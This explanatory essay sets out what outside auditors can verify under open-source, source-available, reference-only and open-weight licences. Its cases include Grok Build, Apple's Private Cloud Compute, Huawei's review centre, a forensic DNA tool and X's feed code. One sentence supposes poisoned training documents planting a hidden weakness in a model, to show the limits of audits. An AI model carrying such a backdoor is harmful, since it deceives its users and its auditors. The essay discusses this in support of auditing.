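# Source-available and reference-only licences for AI systems, and what outside auditors can verify

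## What do the different kinds of release contain, and what do their licences allow?

AI releases differ in how much outsiders can inspect. Some companies publish source code under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use and change it. Others use source-available licences, which let people read the code but restrict what they may do with it. The narrowest of these, reference-only licences, allow reading for a stated purpose and little else. A company may also offer a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for download, or give customers a finished program without its source code. Security researchers, academics and hired auditors use the released material to check safety claims, such as that a program does not send private files to its maker or that a model refuses dangerous requests. What they can verify depends on which parts the company released and on the terms it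 attached to them.

### One system and its parts

Grok Build is a coding assistant that reads a software project, changes its files and runs commands when a programmer asks it to. Its maker, SpaceXAI (still called xAI by many people), published the program's source code on 15 July 2026. *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (SpaceXAI, 2026) says readers can now see how the program works "from context assembly to tool-call dispatch".

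Those two phrases cover most of the work of the client, the part that runs on the user's machine. The client gathers the programmer's request, relevant files and some instructions into one block of text, called the context, and sends it to a language model. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request to edit a file or run a command, and the client carries it out. SpaceXAI did not publish the model, which normally runs on the company's servers.

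Anyone can read the client's source. Anyone who installs the ready-made program also has its binary, the form a machine executes, which is much harder to read. The company keeps the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it turns input into output. It also keeps the serving code that runs the model, any filters that screen requests and replies on the server, and the server-side settings, which are values an operator can send out to change how a program behaves without changing the program. Outsiders cannot see any of these unless the company gives them access.

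The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, can be stored in the client or on the server. When OpenAI released Codex, a comparable client, its code was public, so Willison (2025) could quote its main prompt in *openai/codex*. An operator can still add instructions on the server, and these would not appear in the client's code.

SpaceXAI released the code during a row about privacy. The day before, it had come out that running the command in a directory could upload the entire directory to the company's cloud storage, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. One user who had run it in a home directory reported that it had uploaded SSH keys (files that grant access to other machines) and a password database. The company disabled the feature, and Elon Musk promised that it would delete everything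 uploaded so far. Someone who reads the published client can look for code that sends files out, but can't tell from it whether the company deleted the uploaded files from its servers.

### Code, binaries and weights

A programmer who wants a client to ask before deleting a file writes an instruction for this in the source code, where a reader can find it. A compiler then translates the source into a binary. This usually removes comments and many of the names that made the code easy to understand, but the logic remains, and decompilation (reconstructing readable code from a binary) can recover a rough version of it.

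Weights, unlike source code, can't be understood by reading them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, put the weights of its model *Kimi-K3* online in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the files come to 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*. A person reading one number per second would need close to 89,000 years, and would still know nothing more about the model's refusals. The refusals come from training, which adjusted all the numbers together until the outputs were what the developers wanted, and no single number has a meaning that a reader could look up. Auditors therefore have to run a model or analyse its internal computation with special tools. The code that loads the weights and does the arithmetic is readable, but it is much the same for a model that refuses and one that doesn't.

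Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on new examples, and Moonshot AI expressly permits this. A popular analogy treats weights as a kind of binary. *An "AI Model Component" Note for Open Source Licenses*, by the French consultancy inno3, holds that weights are functionally equivalent to object code (compiled code), with the training data and training scripts as the matching source. It also holds that weights determine behaviour but nobody can modify them without the information that produced them. The claim about modification is too strong, because fine-tuning doesn't require that information.

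Weights also differ from a binary in a way that matters more for auditing. A binary is built from human-written source code that sets out the program's logic, whereas weights come from running a training program on a very large dataset, and the rules the model ended up with are not written in either. If both were published, an auditor could learn a good deal about how the model was made, but still could not read its logic the way they can read a client's logic in its source code.

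### Licences by what they permit

A licence is the copyright owner's permission to do things that the law would otherwise reserve to the owner. An auditor needs to read the source code, and a serious check usually also requires building the program from it and running the result, sometimes with modifications, such as extra logging that records every file the program opens. Redistribution matters when a second team wants to repeat the work on the same material. The auditor also needs to be free to publish the findings, good or bad.

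*The Open Source Definition* (2006), from the Open Source Initiative, is the usual standard for open source and lists ten criteria that a licence must meet. The publisher must supply the source in the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify it, so deliberately scrambled code does not count. Recipients may change the program and pass it on. The licence may not exclude any person or group, or restrict use "in a specific field of endeavor". These last two rules matter a lot to auditors, because a licence that banned security testing, or use by the publisher's critics, would not qualify. Grok Build's client came out under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

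The ten criteria govern the terms on which a program is distributed and do not require a company to publish the rest of its system. Running software on a server usually does not count as distributing it, so a firm can modify open-source code and offer it as an online service without having to give users the source code. As inno3 points out, the Affero licence (AGPL) closes this gap by requiring the operator to offer the code to people who use the program over a network. Apache 2.0 has no such requirement.

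Source-available business licences are meant to protect the publisher's sales. The terms of WemX (2026), a small software vendor outside AI, are broadly typical. The code is public for "transparency, inspection, contribution, installation, and permitted self-hosted use", but using the software requires a licence key from the vendor, and access to the code does not include a general right to modify or redistribute it. An auditor can therefore read the code but may need the vendor's cooperation to see it run. Auditors also need to check the licence attached to the exact version they are examining, because terms change. As Willison noted, the database maker Redis went back to an open-source licence in May 2025, and Elasticsearch had done so the year before.

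Reference-only licences are narrower still. The Microsoft Reference Source License allows "reference use", which means consulting the software inside the licensee's own company, "in read only form", to debug or maintain the company's own products or make them work better with Microsoft's. It excludes distribution outside the company. The permitted purposes do not include examining Microsoft's code for safety, and none of them covers an academic with no product to debug. Microsoft's *Shared Source Licensing* describes the company's reference-only licence more generously, as a way for people to gain a deeper understanding of a technology's inner workings, but the licence text is stricter and is legally binding.

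Mega, a cloud-storage company that operates under New Zealand law, wrote its Limited Code Review Licence of January 2016 for auditors. It lets anyone access, analyse and test the code "for the sole purpose of analysing it for defects", and it counts backdoors as defects. Reviewers may publish excerpts for review and commentary if they credit the company and tell recipients about the licence. These terms are far more useful to a safety researcher than Microsoft's. But Mega can end the permission "at any time, without notice, for any reason or no reason", for one licensee or for all, so a reviewer who found something embarrassing could lose access before finishing the work.

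The successor, which Mega dated 14 May 2025, is wider in most respects. It adds compiling, non-commercial distribution, and modification to fix defects or to get the code working on other platforms. On publication it looks narrower. The clause about excerpts no longer mentions commentary, and recipients "must agree to be bound" by the licence. Taken literally, a researcher who printed ten lines of Mega's code in an article would need the agreement of every reader. The sentence is grammatically muddled and Mega may not have meant this, and whether a court would enforce it is another matter, but a cautious lawyer would notice it. (Apple, too, uses a limited-use licence for some of the code that it shows to security researchers.)

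Open-weight licences tend to give researchers broad rights and restrict competitors. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 grants the right to run, fine-tune, publish and sell copies of the model, in language close to the permissive MIT licence, but adds conditions. A company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if its group revenue exceeds 20 million US dollars over any twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. The company's earlier Kimi K2 licence, of July 2025, had only the display requirement. Willison credits Moonshot with calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". This is accurate because the revenue conditions would fail the Open Source Definition.

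Such conditions can unintentionally exclude auditors. The French company Mistral released its coding model Devstral 2 in December 2025 under a modified MIT licence that grants no rights to anyone whose employer has monthly revenue above 20 million dollars. A university group could probably still use the model, but a large accounting or security firm, where a regulator might well look for an auditor, would have no right under that licence even to run it. Some other developers instead restrict what their models may be used for. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* describes these "responsible AI" licences as common among shared models, and as incompatible with open source because they discriminate between uses.

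Proprietary binaries are the most closed kind of release. Terms vary by vendor, but customers typically get little more than the right to run the program, and many vendors forbid decompilation.

| Kind of release | Read | Build | Run | Modify | Redistribute | Publish findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source (e.g. Apache 2.0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source-available business terms (e.g. WemX) | Yes | For permitted use | With a licence key | Restricted | Restricted | Depends on the licence |
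| Microsoft Reference Source License | Inside one's own company, for its own products | No | No | No | Not outside the company | No right to publish code; findings not mentioned |
| Mega, review licence of 2016 | Yes, to find defects | As far as testing needs it | For testing | Not granted | For review and commentary | Yes, with excerpts |
| Mega, licence of 2025 | Yes | Yes | Non-commercially | Fixes and portability only | Non-commercially | Excerpts, if recipients accept the licence |
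| Custom open weights (e.g. Kimi K3) | Files open, but numbers carry no readable meaning | Not applicable to weights | Yes; conditions for large firms | Yes, including fine-tuning | Yes; conditions for large firms | Yes |
| Proprietary binary | No source | No | Yes | Usually no | Usually no | Depends on contract and law |

### What "open source" means for a model

The Open Source Definition requires source code in the preferred form for modification, and a trained model has no obvious equivalent. The Open Source Initiative addressed this in October 2024 with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Under this definition, an open-source AI system must come with the freedom to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Its developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the definition calls "data information".

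Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must cover all the data, including any the developer cannot share, and explain their origin, selection, labelling and filtering. The developer must also list the data that are publicly available or obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get them. The definition does not require the developer to release the data themselves. Later summaries by the initiative's own people make the rule sound stricter than it is. In *Data is the key to Open Source AI*, for example, Maffulli, speaking as its executive director, gave it as "Full dataset (unless legally impossible)".

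Many free-software advocates think the omission is fatal. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, written for the non-profit Software Freedom Conservancy, Kühn (2024) objects that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process that created these systems without the training sets. He traces the mistake to a decision that some existing system had to qualify, and the Open Source Initiative's own account confirms that its board required real examples "rooted in current practice". Kühn calls openly licensed training data the ideal but doubts that anyone yet knows what the definition should require. He would have preferred the initiative to publish recommendations and wait.

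The Open Source Initiative's reply is mostly about law. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written about a draft of the definition, uses the example of the Pile, the text collection behind the Pythia models. The Pile went offline after a copyright complaint in the United States, but sharing it appears to be legal in Japan. If the definition required the dataset, Pythia could be open source only in Japan, and could stop being open source on the day of a takedown. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on many separate devices, never creates a dataset to publish. The initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) adds the examples of medical records, whose subjects may agree to training but not to publication, and European copyright rules that allow text mining but not redistribution of the texts.

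This argument is hard to fault on what a developer can lawfully publish, but it is less useful to an auditor, because a substantially equivalent model is still a different model. If someone had planted a few poisoned documents in the original training set to give the model a hidden weakness, a copy retrained from the description might well lack that weakness. The description is also the developer's own account, and outsiders cannot check it against data they have never seen. These problems are smaller where the data are public, since the developer must at least say where to get them.

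Outsiders had trouble even confirming that the required components existed. While the Open Source Initiative was drafting its definition of open source AI, volunteers reviewed 13 systems whose makers called them open. The initiative reported that most volunteers could not finish because they could not find the documentation. Pythia, OLMo, T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral lacked required components. The initiative listed Falcon as withholding data information in its post on the draft, but as needing only a different licence in the final report. It concluded that it should keep certifying licences rather than individual systems, so the label on any given model depends largely on what its developer discloses.

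Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, told FOSS Force (2025) that the new definition had failed to stop "openwashing", the practice of calling things open source when they are not. In the same article, Amanda Brock of the industry body OpenUK argued for judging software, data, models and weights separately. That approach suits auditing, because whether a system as a whole is open is too coarse a question for auditors to act on.

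### Four tests

Each of these releases can be assessed more precisely with four tests. The first is behaviour, or what the released material does, as far as an outsider can tell by reading or running it. The second is completeness, or whether the company left out anything that would change that finding. The third is correspondence, or whether the material examined is the same as what is in service. The fourth is permission, or whether the outsider may lawfully examine the material and publish the result.

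A release can easily pass one test without passing another. The client for SpaceXAI's *Grok Build* passes on permission, since Apache 2.0 lets anyone analyse it and write about it. Correspondence between the public code and the client people run is harder to establish. According to the introductory file in the public code, the company periodically copies the source from its internal code store, and a small file records which internal version was copied. Outsiders cannot open that store, and most users install a ready-made binary, so reading the public code does not show what those users are running. A user who compiles the client from the published source can know which client code is on that one machine.

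The position is nearly the reverse for the uploads of July 2026. The company published its source code after the complaints, so the best evidence of what the program had been doing is the old binary, which is what actually ran and is still on the machines of the people who complained. The binary is much harder to read than the source code, and the right to reverse-engineer it is less certain.

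## What can an auditor establish from code that may only be read?

Suppose a coding assistant's client must ask the user before running any command the model has labelled dangerous. An auditor who reads the source code can confirm that this rule exists, see which labels trigger it, and check whether another part of the program can skip it. But the model assigns the labels, so the number of dangerous commands it misses depends on its weights. To find that number, the auditor has to run the system on realistic commands and count the misses.

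By reading code, an auditor can find functions the company never mentioned, lines that copy users' text into a log, hard-coded limits, and ordinary coding mistakes. Reading reveals much less about how often something happens or how the program handles inputs its programmers did not expect. An auditor can also show that something is in the code more easily than rule it out. One line that sends files to an outside server is enough to show that the code contains such a function, but showing that no such line exists requires all of the code, since the line could be in a part the company withheld.

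### A hidden function in DNA software

In 2010 New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that estimates how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is in evidence containing several people's DNA. According to ProPublica, the office used the tool in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 until 2017, and successfully opposed defence lawyers' requests to examine the source code.

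That changed with a federal case, *U.S. v. Johnson*. In July 2016, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Judge Valerie Caproni held that the code was relevant and admissible, at least at a pretrial hearing on the expert evidence. She was the first judge to make the laboratory give it to the defence. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, read it and found a function, previously unknown to outsiders, that discarded data under certain circumstances. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* describes the function as contrary to the method the laboratory had set out in testimony, peer-reviewed publications and at conferences.

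Adams could compare the code with the laboratory's published method, which the program did not follow. Testing the program from outside might have turned up some odd results, but a tester who did not suspect the function would have had no particular reason to try the samples that triggered it. A validation study also does not cover later changes to the code. Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019) examined such changes in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* and stressed that seemingly minor ones can be significant.

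Reading the code could not show how often the function was triggered or which way it skewed results, because both depended on what was in the samples. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accuser*, found that 104 of 439 samples (23.7%) triggered it. They also found that it skewed results towards false inclusion, making people whose DNA was not in a sample look more like contributors than they should have.

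Caproni's original order also barred the parties from sharing or discussing the code, so other defendants could not check what the function had done in their own cases. She lifted the order in late 2017, after ProPublica filed a motion arguing that the public had an interest in the code. ProPublica then posted the code on GitHub. In its article *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the defence lawyer Christopher Flood said that everybody who had been the subject of one of the tool's reports could now find out how inaccurate it was. The figures from Matthews and colleagues came two years later. A single expert had discovered the function while under a gag order, but other people needed access to the code before they could measure the function's effects and apply the finding to other cases.

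### The source Apple published

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is a cloud service that answers AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. As with the DNA tool, readers can check the code against published claims, and Apple's are unusually definite. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the service must use personal data only to fulfil the user's request. It must never make the data available to anyone else, including Apple staff, and must not keep it after the response, "including via logging or for debugging".

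In October 2024 the company published the source of what Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* calls "certain key components". The post describes four projects:

- **CloudAttestation** constructs and validates attestations, which are signed statements of the software that a server has loaded. A reader can check what goes into a statement, and whether the validating code rejects one that is incomplete or wrong.
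- **Thimble** includes privatecloudcomputed, a background program on the user's device that relies on CloudAttestation to decide which servers to trust. A reader can look for any route by which a request could leave the device without passing that check.
- **splunkloggingd** filters the logs that a server may send out, to guard against accidental disclosure. Its existence already tells a reader that some logs do leave the servers. The code shows the filter's rules, which a reader can compare with the promise about logging.
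- **srd_tools** contains the tooling for a research environment in which outsiders can run Apple's published server software on a Mac. A reader can see how the tools start that software, which helps in judging how closely the environment resembles a real server.

An auditor can tell from the log filter's code which kinds of message it lets through, but not whether a permitted message ever contains a sentence from somebody's email. That depends on the other programs that write the messages, and on the emails themselves. An auditor could trace some of this by reading those programs, if Apple had published all of them, but would still need to test with realistic emails.

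Thimble is probably the most useful of the four to an auditor, because it runs on devices that researchers own, where they can compare the source with what they observe. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) studied the device side of the system. PCC uses digital tokens so that a server can check that a request is legitimate without learning who sent it. The device obtains a token-granting token, exchanges it for a batch of one-time tokens, and uses one of these for a request. This is part of how Apple intends to keep its promise that nobody can link a request to a user or to the user's other requests.

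Dittmar and colleagues extracted tokens from a device's keychain, where Apple's systems store passwords and keys. They expected the tokens to follow Privacy Pass, a published specification, but each one-time token came with an extra value, called a salt, that Privacy Pass does not include. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* notes that the same deviation appears in Apple's source code, so a careful reader could have found it without touching a device, by comparing the code with the specification. Its presence in the code also makes it unlikely that the salt was an artefact of the team's extraction. The team concluded that Private Cloud Compute follows its published protocol, but that certain design choices could still expose private information unintentionally. They reported every finding to Apple before publication, and Apple clarified its documentation but left the protocol unchanged.

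Other findings came only from using the service. The team tried Apple's AI features to see which ones contacted PCC, and found that even summarising an email did. The device decides when to contact PCC without notifying the user, and has no setting that restricts it to local models. The team also sent more than 40,000 requests to measure the quality of the answers, and got results somewhat below Apple's official claims on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. Reading the source that Apple released could not have revealed the quality or bias of the answers, because a model produces them.

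Source code contains some things that running a program would never reveal. In a Hacker News discussion of the release, a reader who has written a book on analysing crashes in iPhone software described searching the code for "rdar", the prefix of links to Apple's internal bug tracker. These links mark places where engineers had noted a fault or worked around one. The reader wished they had two weeks to go through the details.

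Reading code can also help an auditor find coding defects. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, Apple paid a researcher called Drinor $150,000 for reporting a path traversal flaw in PCC. Such a flaw occurs when a program does not check a file name properly, so an attacker can use a specially written name to reach files elsewhere on the machine. This one could have let an attacker write files with full privileges while a server was starting up, and redirect sensitive data about AI requests to an outside server. An experienced reader can often spot the missing check in source code, but Drinor may instead have found the flaw in the server software's binaries, which Apple also publishes.

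### What Apple kept back

*PCC* (2024), a review of the design by the security firm Trail of Bits, called its conventional security excellent but warned that the amount of outside review would depend on what code Apple released. Apple released rather little. The repository was about 1.5 megabytes in April 2025, and 9to5Mac's *Security Bite* listed nine directories in it. Three of them, CloudAttestation, Thimble and srd_tools, are projects that Apple had described, but the list does not name splunkloggingd. The rest include components for performance metrics, remote diagnostics and security monitoring. 9to5Mac had to guess what several of the nine were for. It suggested that Thimble might deal with cryptographic keys or secure hardware, which is quite different from Apple's description.

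That list includes neither the language model nor the software that computes its answers. Apple promised to publish binaries for the rest of the system, including the operating system and the applications, according to its announcement as reproduced by ComputerBase. Researchers can query demonstration models in the research environment, but these may not behave like the model in service. A reader of the source can therefore check parts of the code that protects a request on its way to the model, but cannot follow the user's text through the program that processes it, where a claim that nothing is kept would be most interesting to test.

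The share of the code that outsiders can read may be shrinking. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run PCC on Google's servers, with new models it had built with Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises that the company will publish all binaries, provide research tools, and give researchers access to live servers through its bounty programme, but it makes no promise about source code.

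### Apple's licence, clause by clause

Apple calls the terms for the PCC source a "limited-use license agreement". The repository's introductory file, *Private Cloud Compute (PCC)* (2024), states that the publication is "intended for security research and verification purposes only". This purpose covers a safety auditor and also an interested amateur, whom Apple expressly welcomes in the file. Microsoft's reference licence would cover neither, since it is for companies looking after their own products.

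Saagar Jha called Apple's licence a "limited 90-day license" in a comment that appears in *Security Research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024), a round-up of reactions with nearly the same title as Apple's post. Apple put the code on GitHub, which requires that users be able to view public code and fork it (copy it into their own accounts). Jha, who is not a lawyer, thought this requirement was in tension with a restrictive licence. By April 2025 the repository had 75 forks.

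The closest guide to how Apple handles the remaining points is its *Corecrypto Internal Use License Agreement* of March 2023, which covers the source code of its cryptography library. This is a separate contract and does not govern the PCC code. But Apple wrote it for the same kind of reader, with the same 90-day limit, and its terms show what such a limited licence can mean in practice.

The purpose clause allows use only for "verifying the security characteristics and correct functioning" of the software. The 90 days run from the date of download. The licence doesn't forbid a second download, so the limit may be only an inconvenience while Apple keeps the code online. But if Apple took it down, a reviewer whose findings were challenged six months later would have no right to run the code again to defend them.

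The corecrypto licence allows people to compile the code and run it on machines they own or control, inside their own organisation, which is more than "reference-only" suggests. It does not mention modification, and it reserves every right it does not grant. It is therefore unclear whether an auditor may add a few lines to record what the program keeps in memory, which is a normal way to test a claim about data retention.

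Apple's licence forbids redistributing the software "or any portions thereof". Taken literally, this rules out printing even a short extract in a paper, which Mega's 2016 review licence expressly allowed. A second team repeating the work would have to get its own copy from Apple. The licence has no terms on publishing findings. A reviewer can presumably describe a flaw in their own words, but readers would have to obtain the code themselves to check whether the description was fair.

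The agreement ends automatically, without notice, if the reviewer breaks any of its terms, and the reviewer must then destroy all copies. This is less arbitrary than Mega's right to withdraw permission for no reason. But a reviewer who quoted ten lines in a blog post could, on a strict reading, lose the right to keep the evidence for the post's claims.

### Huawei's source and Huawei's equipment

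British reviewers had much better access to the source code of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, than readers of Apple's repository have to PCC, but they still could not establish that the code they reviewed was the code in use. According to Fortune (2019), Huawei agreed in 2010 to set up a laboratory where its employees would help representatives of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, examine its equipment and software. The laboratory, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), is in Banbury and belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary. An oversight board reports on its work to the government each year, and the fifth report was the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

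GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre wanted the laboratory to be able to compile Huawei's source itself and show that the result was equivalent to the binary in British networks. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes an earlier board report as calling for "repeatable builds" of all products deployed in the country. The same report raised a problem with completeness, which was that Huawei did not keep sufficient control over the security-critical software from other companies in its products.

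The board's report of 28 March 2019 found "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence", as quoted in Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). Fortune noted that Huawei also could not prove that the code it had submitted for review was exactly the code running in its equipment. *Huawei cyber vulnerabilities* quotes the board's conclusion that it could provide "only limited assurance" about managing the risks to national security in the long term.

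Because of these two problems, reviewers learn much more from finding a dangerous mistake in the submitted source than from finding nothing wrong. Such a mistake is very probably in the equipment too, because a vendor has little reason to add faults to the copy it shows to inspectors. If reviewers find nothing wrong, the equipment could still contain something that the submitted copy does not.

In its report for 2020, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) recorded Huawei's "progress on binary equivalence", in line with expectations, and repairs to several other specific faults from earlier reports. But the laboratory was still finding problems, and the board saw "no overall improvement" during the year towards the quality that the National Cyber Security Centre expected. Matching source to binary confirms that reviewers are reading the right code, but it does not show that the code is good.

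### Is restricted reading transparency in name only?

Huawei claimed more for the review than the reviewers did. Its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, responded to the report on 1 April 2019. In the account published by Huawei (2019), the first thing the report attests is that "Huawei's equipment has no backdoors". According to Skadden's narrower summary, the reviewers did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Nobody had been able to match the source code to the equipment, so a review of the source could not have shown that the equipment was free of backdoors. A company can thus use a restricted review to make reassuring claims in its press releases that the evidence does not support.

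Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* gave a better reply, arguing that finding these problems showed that the arrangement was working properly. That argument is fair for defects in the source.

Apple's release drew similar criticism. One participant in the Hacker News discussion called it "smoke and mirrors", arguing that outsiders could not detect a backdoor in Apple's chips. Another objected that Apple controls both the servers and the software, so a customer cannot verify that it isn't saving their data or sending them elsewhere; kfreds agreed with this last point. The reply was that the design reduces what users must trust blindly to a short and explicit list, and that Apple would have to lie outright to cheat. Another participant added that shareholders can sue a company that makes false claims about its systems.

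This reply defended PCC's whole design, and kfreds's argument relied partly on reproducible builds, which let outsiders confirm that a binary came from particular source code. Dittmar and colleagues list the lack of such builds among PCC's problems. Without them, the published source is closer to a very detailed promise about how the software works. Such a promise is still useful, because a researcher can compare a few hundred lines of device code with what the device does, whereas a privacy policy is seldom precise enough for anyone to prove it wrong. In the DNA case, one reader made such a comparison and refuted the laboratory's specific description of its method.

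It is harder to show that outside readers deter companies from hiding functions, because nobody can count the functions that programmers decided not to write. New York's laboratory spent years opposing access, so its record is not evidence of how it would have behaved if it had expected readers from the start. Huawei did expect readers, and its software still had serious and systematic defects after more than eight years of review. That is evidence that review alone does not make code good, though a company may well try harder to avoid being caught with a deliberate backdoor than with careless mistakes. A company that wanted to hide something could also put it in a component that it does not publish.

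In the same discussion, mike_hearn, a participant who had worked with clients on related technology, argued that an outside auditor would have to check every new version, and that most companies refuse this because they fear it would slow them down. mike_hearn considered spies or saboteurs a less plausible threat than executives who later decide to weaken the protection, perhaps quite openly, for reasons they think good. To spot such a change in the source, a reviewer has to compare the old version with the new one, but under terms like corecrypto's the right to work with the old version expires after 90 days.

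## What does open-source code add when parts of the system are held back?

An open-source licence has no 90-day limit and lets an auditor experiment on the program as well as read it. The basic experiment is to run the program twice on the same input, with one thing changed between runs, and compare the results. To learn what a component does, for example, the auditor switches it off and runs the program again.

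Removing one component at a time can mislead an auditor when two components overlap. Suppose a social media feed has one filter that drops old posts and another that drops posts from blocked accounts. An old post from a blocked account stays out whichever filter the auditor removes, so a careless auditor might conclude that neither filter does anything. The auditor can avoid this mistake by testing each filter with posts that only that filter would catch.

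If the auditor publishes the inputs, the exact version of the code and the changed lines, a second team can repeat the test without asking the company.

These experiments test only the program the auditor has managed to put together. If the company kept a part back, the auditor has to leave it out or write a substitute, and the result may not hold for the company's own system. X, formerly Twitter, is a good test of how much this matters because its four major releases of code for the "For You" feed between 2023 and 2026 each left out something different.

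### How the feed chooses posts

The introductory file for X's public code (X, 2026) describes how "For You", the feed users see when they open the app, works. A service called Home Mixer collects the user's recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. A component called Thunder then supplies recent posts from those accounts, and another, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts for ones the user may like. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

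Phoenix also helps to rank what remains. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to estimate how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking a post, replying to it or reporting it. Home Mixer multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions that suggest the user would dislike the post, such as blocking its author, have negative weights. These weights are a handful of settings, separate from the millions of trained numbers inside the transformer. The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and sorts the list. A last filter removes spam, violent material and deleted posts.

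According to X, the transformer scores each post independently, so an auditor running an experiment can add or remove one post without changing the predictions for the rest.

### Two posts and three sets of weights

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the transformer makes these predictions about one user and two posts:

| Invented predictions | Like | Reply | "Not interested" |
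|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, a photo of a dog | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Post B, a political argument | 4% | 4% | 2% |

If a like and a reply each have a weight of 1 and "not interested" has a weight of −1, post A scores 0.10 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.10. Post B scores 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.06, so A comes first. Other weights give other orders:

| Invented weights (like, reply, "not interested") | Score of A | Score of B | Comes first |
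|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | A |
| 1, 10, −1 | 0.19 | 0.42 | B |
| 1, 10, −50 | −0.30 | −0.56 | A |

More generally, if a like has weight 1, a reply has weight *r*, and "not interested" carries a penalty of size *n*, then A's lead over B is 0.06 − 0.03*r* + 0.01*n*, so A comes first whenever *r* is less than 2 + *n*/3. Someone who has all the code and both sets of predictions, but doesn't know *r* and *n*, can't tell which post the user will see first. Someone who knows the weights but doesn't have the trained model can't tell either, because they have no percentages to multiply by the weights.

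### March 2023 and January 2026

Twitter's March 2023 release included much of the code around the ranking. The repository's introductory file, *the algorithm*, lists the sources of candidate posts, two rankers, Home Mixer and the filters that control visibility. The company also published the weights it gave to replies and retweets. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered counted as much as 75. Outsiders could therefore see how much the company valued conversation compared with sharing, at least on the day of the release.

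That answer soon went out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that platforms change such weights often, so a table of them is useful only while the company updates it. The file had already changed once when the institute wrote, but *Elon Musk promises to open-source X's algorithm in the next few days* (Jacobs, 2026) found no meaningful update in three years. Social Media Today's *X Pledges To Publish Latest Algorithm Code This Week* reported that various elements had been missing from the start, and that Musk nevertheless kept citing the release as proof of transparency.

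On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish, within seven days, all the code that decides which posts and advertisements X recommends, and to repeat this every four weeks. The January release came under Apache 2.0 and contained a new ranker based on Grok, xAI's language model. X said it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported. The release left out the trained model and the training data. It also left out the weights on actions, which X said it had excluded "for security reasons". Readers could learn, for example, that the feed dropped posts more than a day old, but they could not work out how it would order any two posts that passed the filters.

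John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that both releases were "redacted". He complained that they give people the sense that someone could use the code for auditing or oversight, when "that's not really possible at all". His complaint seems right about the ranking in the January release, but it is too strong for the filters, which a reader could check. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms, ran into the same problem because he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

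The move to a transformer also changed what reading the code can reveal about political bias. Earlier versions showed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published* by Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute. Readers could find these because programmers had written them into the code. The institute holds that a preference for right-wing extremist content is now built into the trained model instead. Nobody could confirm or refute this from the January code, because it didn't include the model.

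### May and August 2026

The first update listed in X's introductory file is dated 15 May, four months after the January release rather than four weeks. It added a script that runs the whole process of finding and ranking posts, code for placing advertisements, and a system called Grox that detects spam and enforces X's rules. It also included a small trained version of Phoenix, with two transformer layers, in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. For the first time, outsiders could run X's ranker without training a model themselves and see how its predictions changed when they altered a user's history.

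X's file gives the scoring formula but no values for the weights. Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* (2026) lists the exact weights, thresholds and age cut-offs among the details still missing. An experimenter could make up weights, as in the example above, but then the order of the posts would partly be the experimenter's choice.

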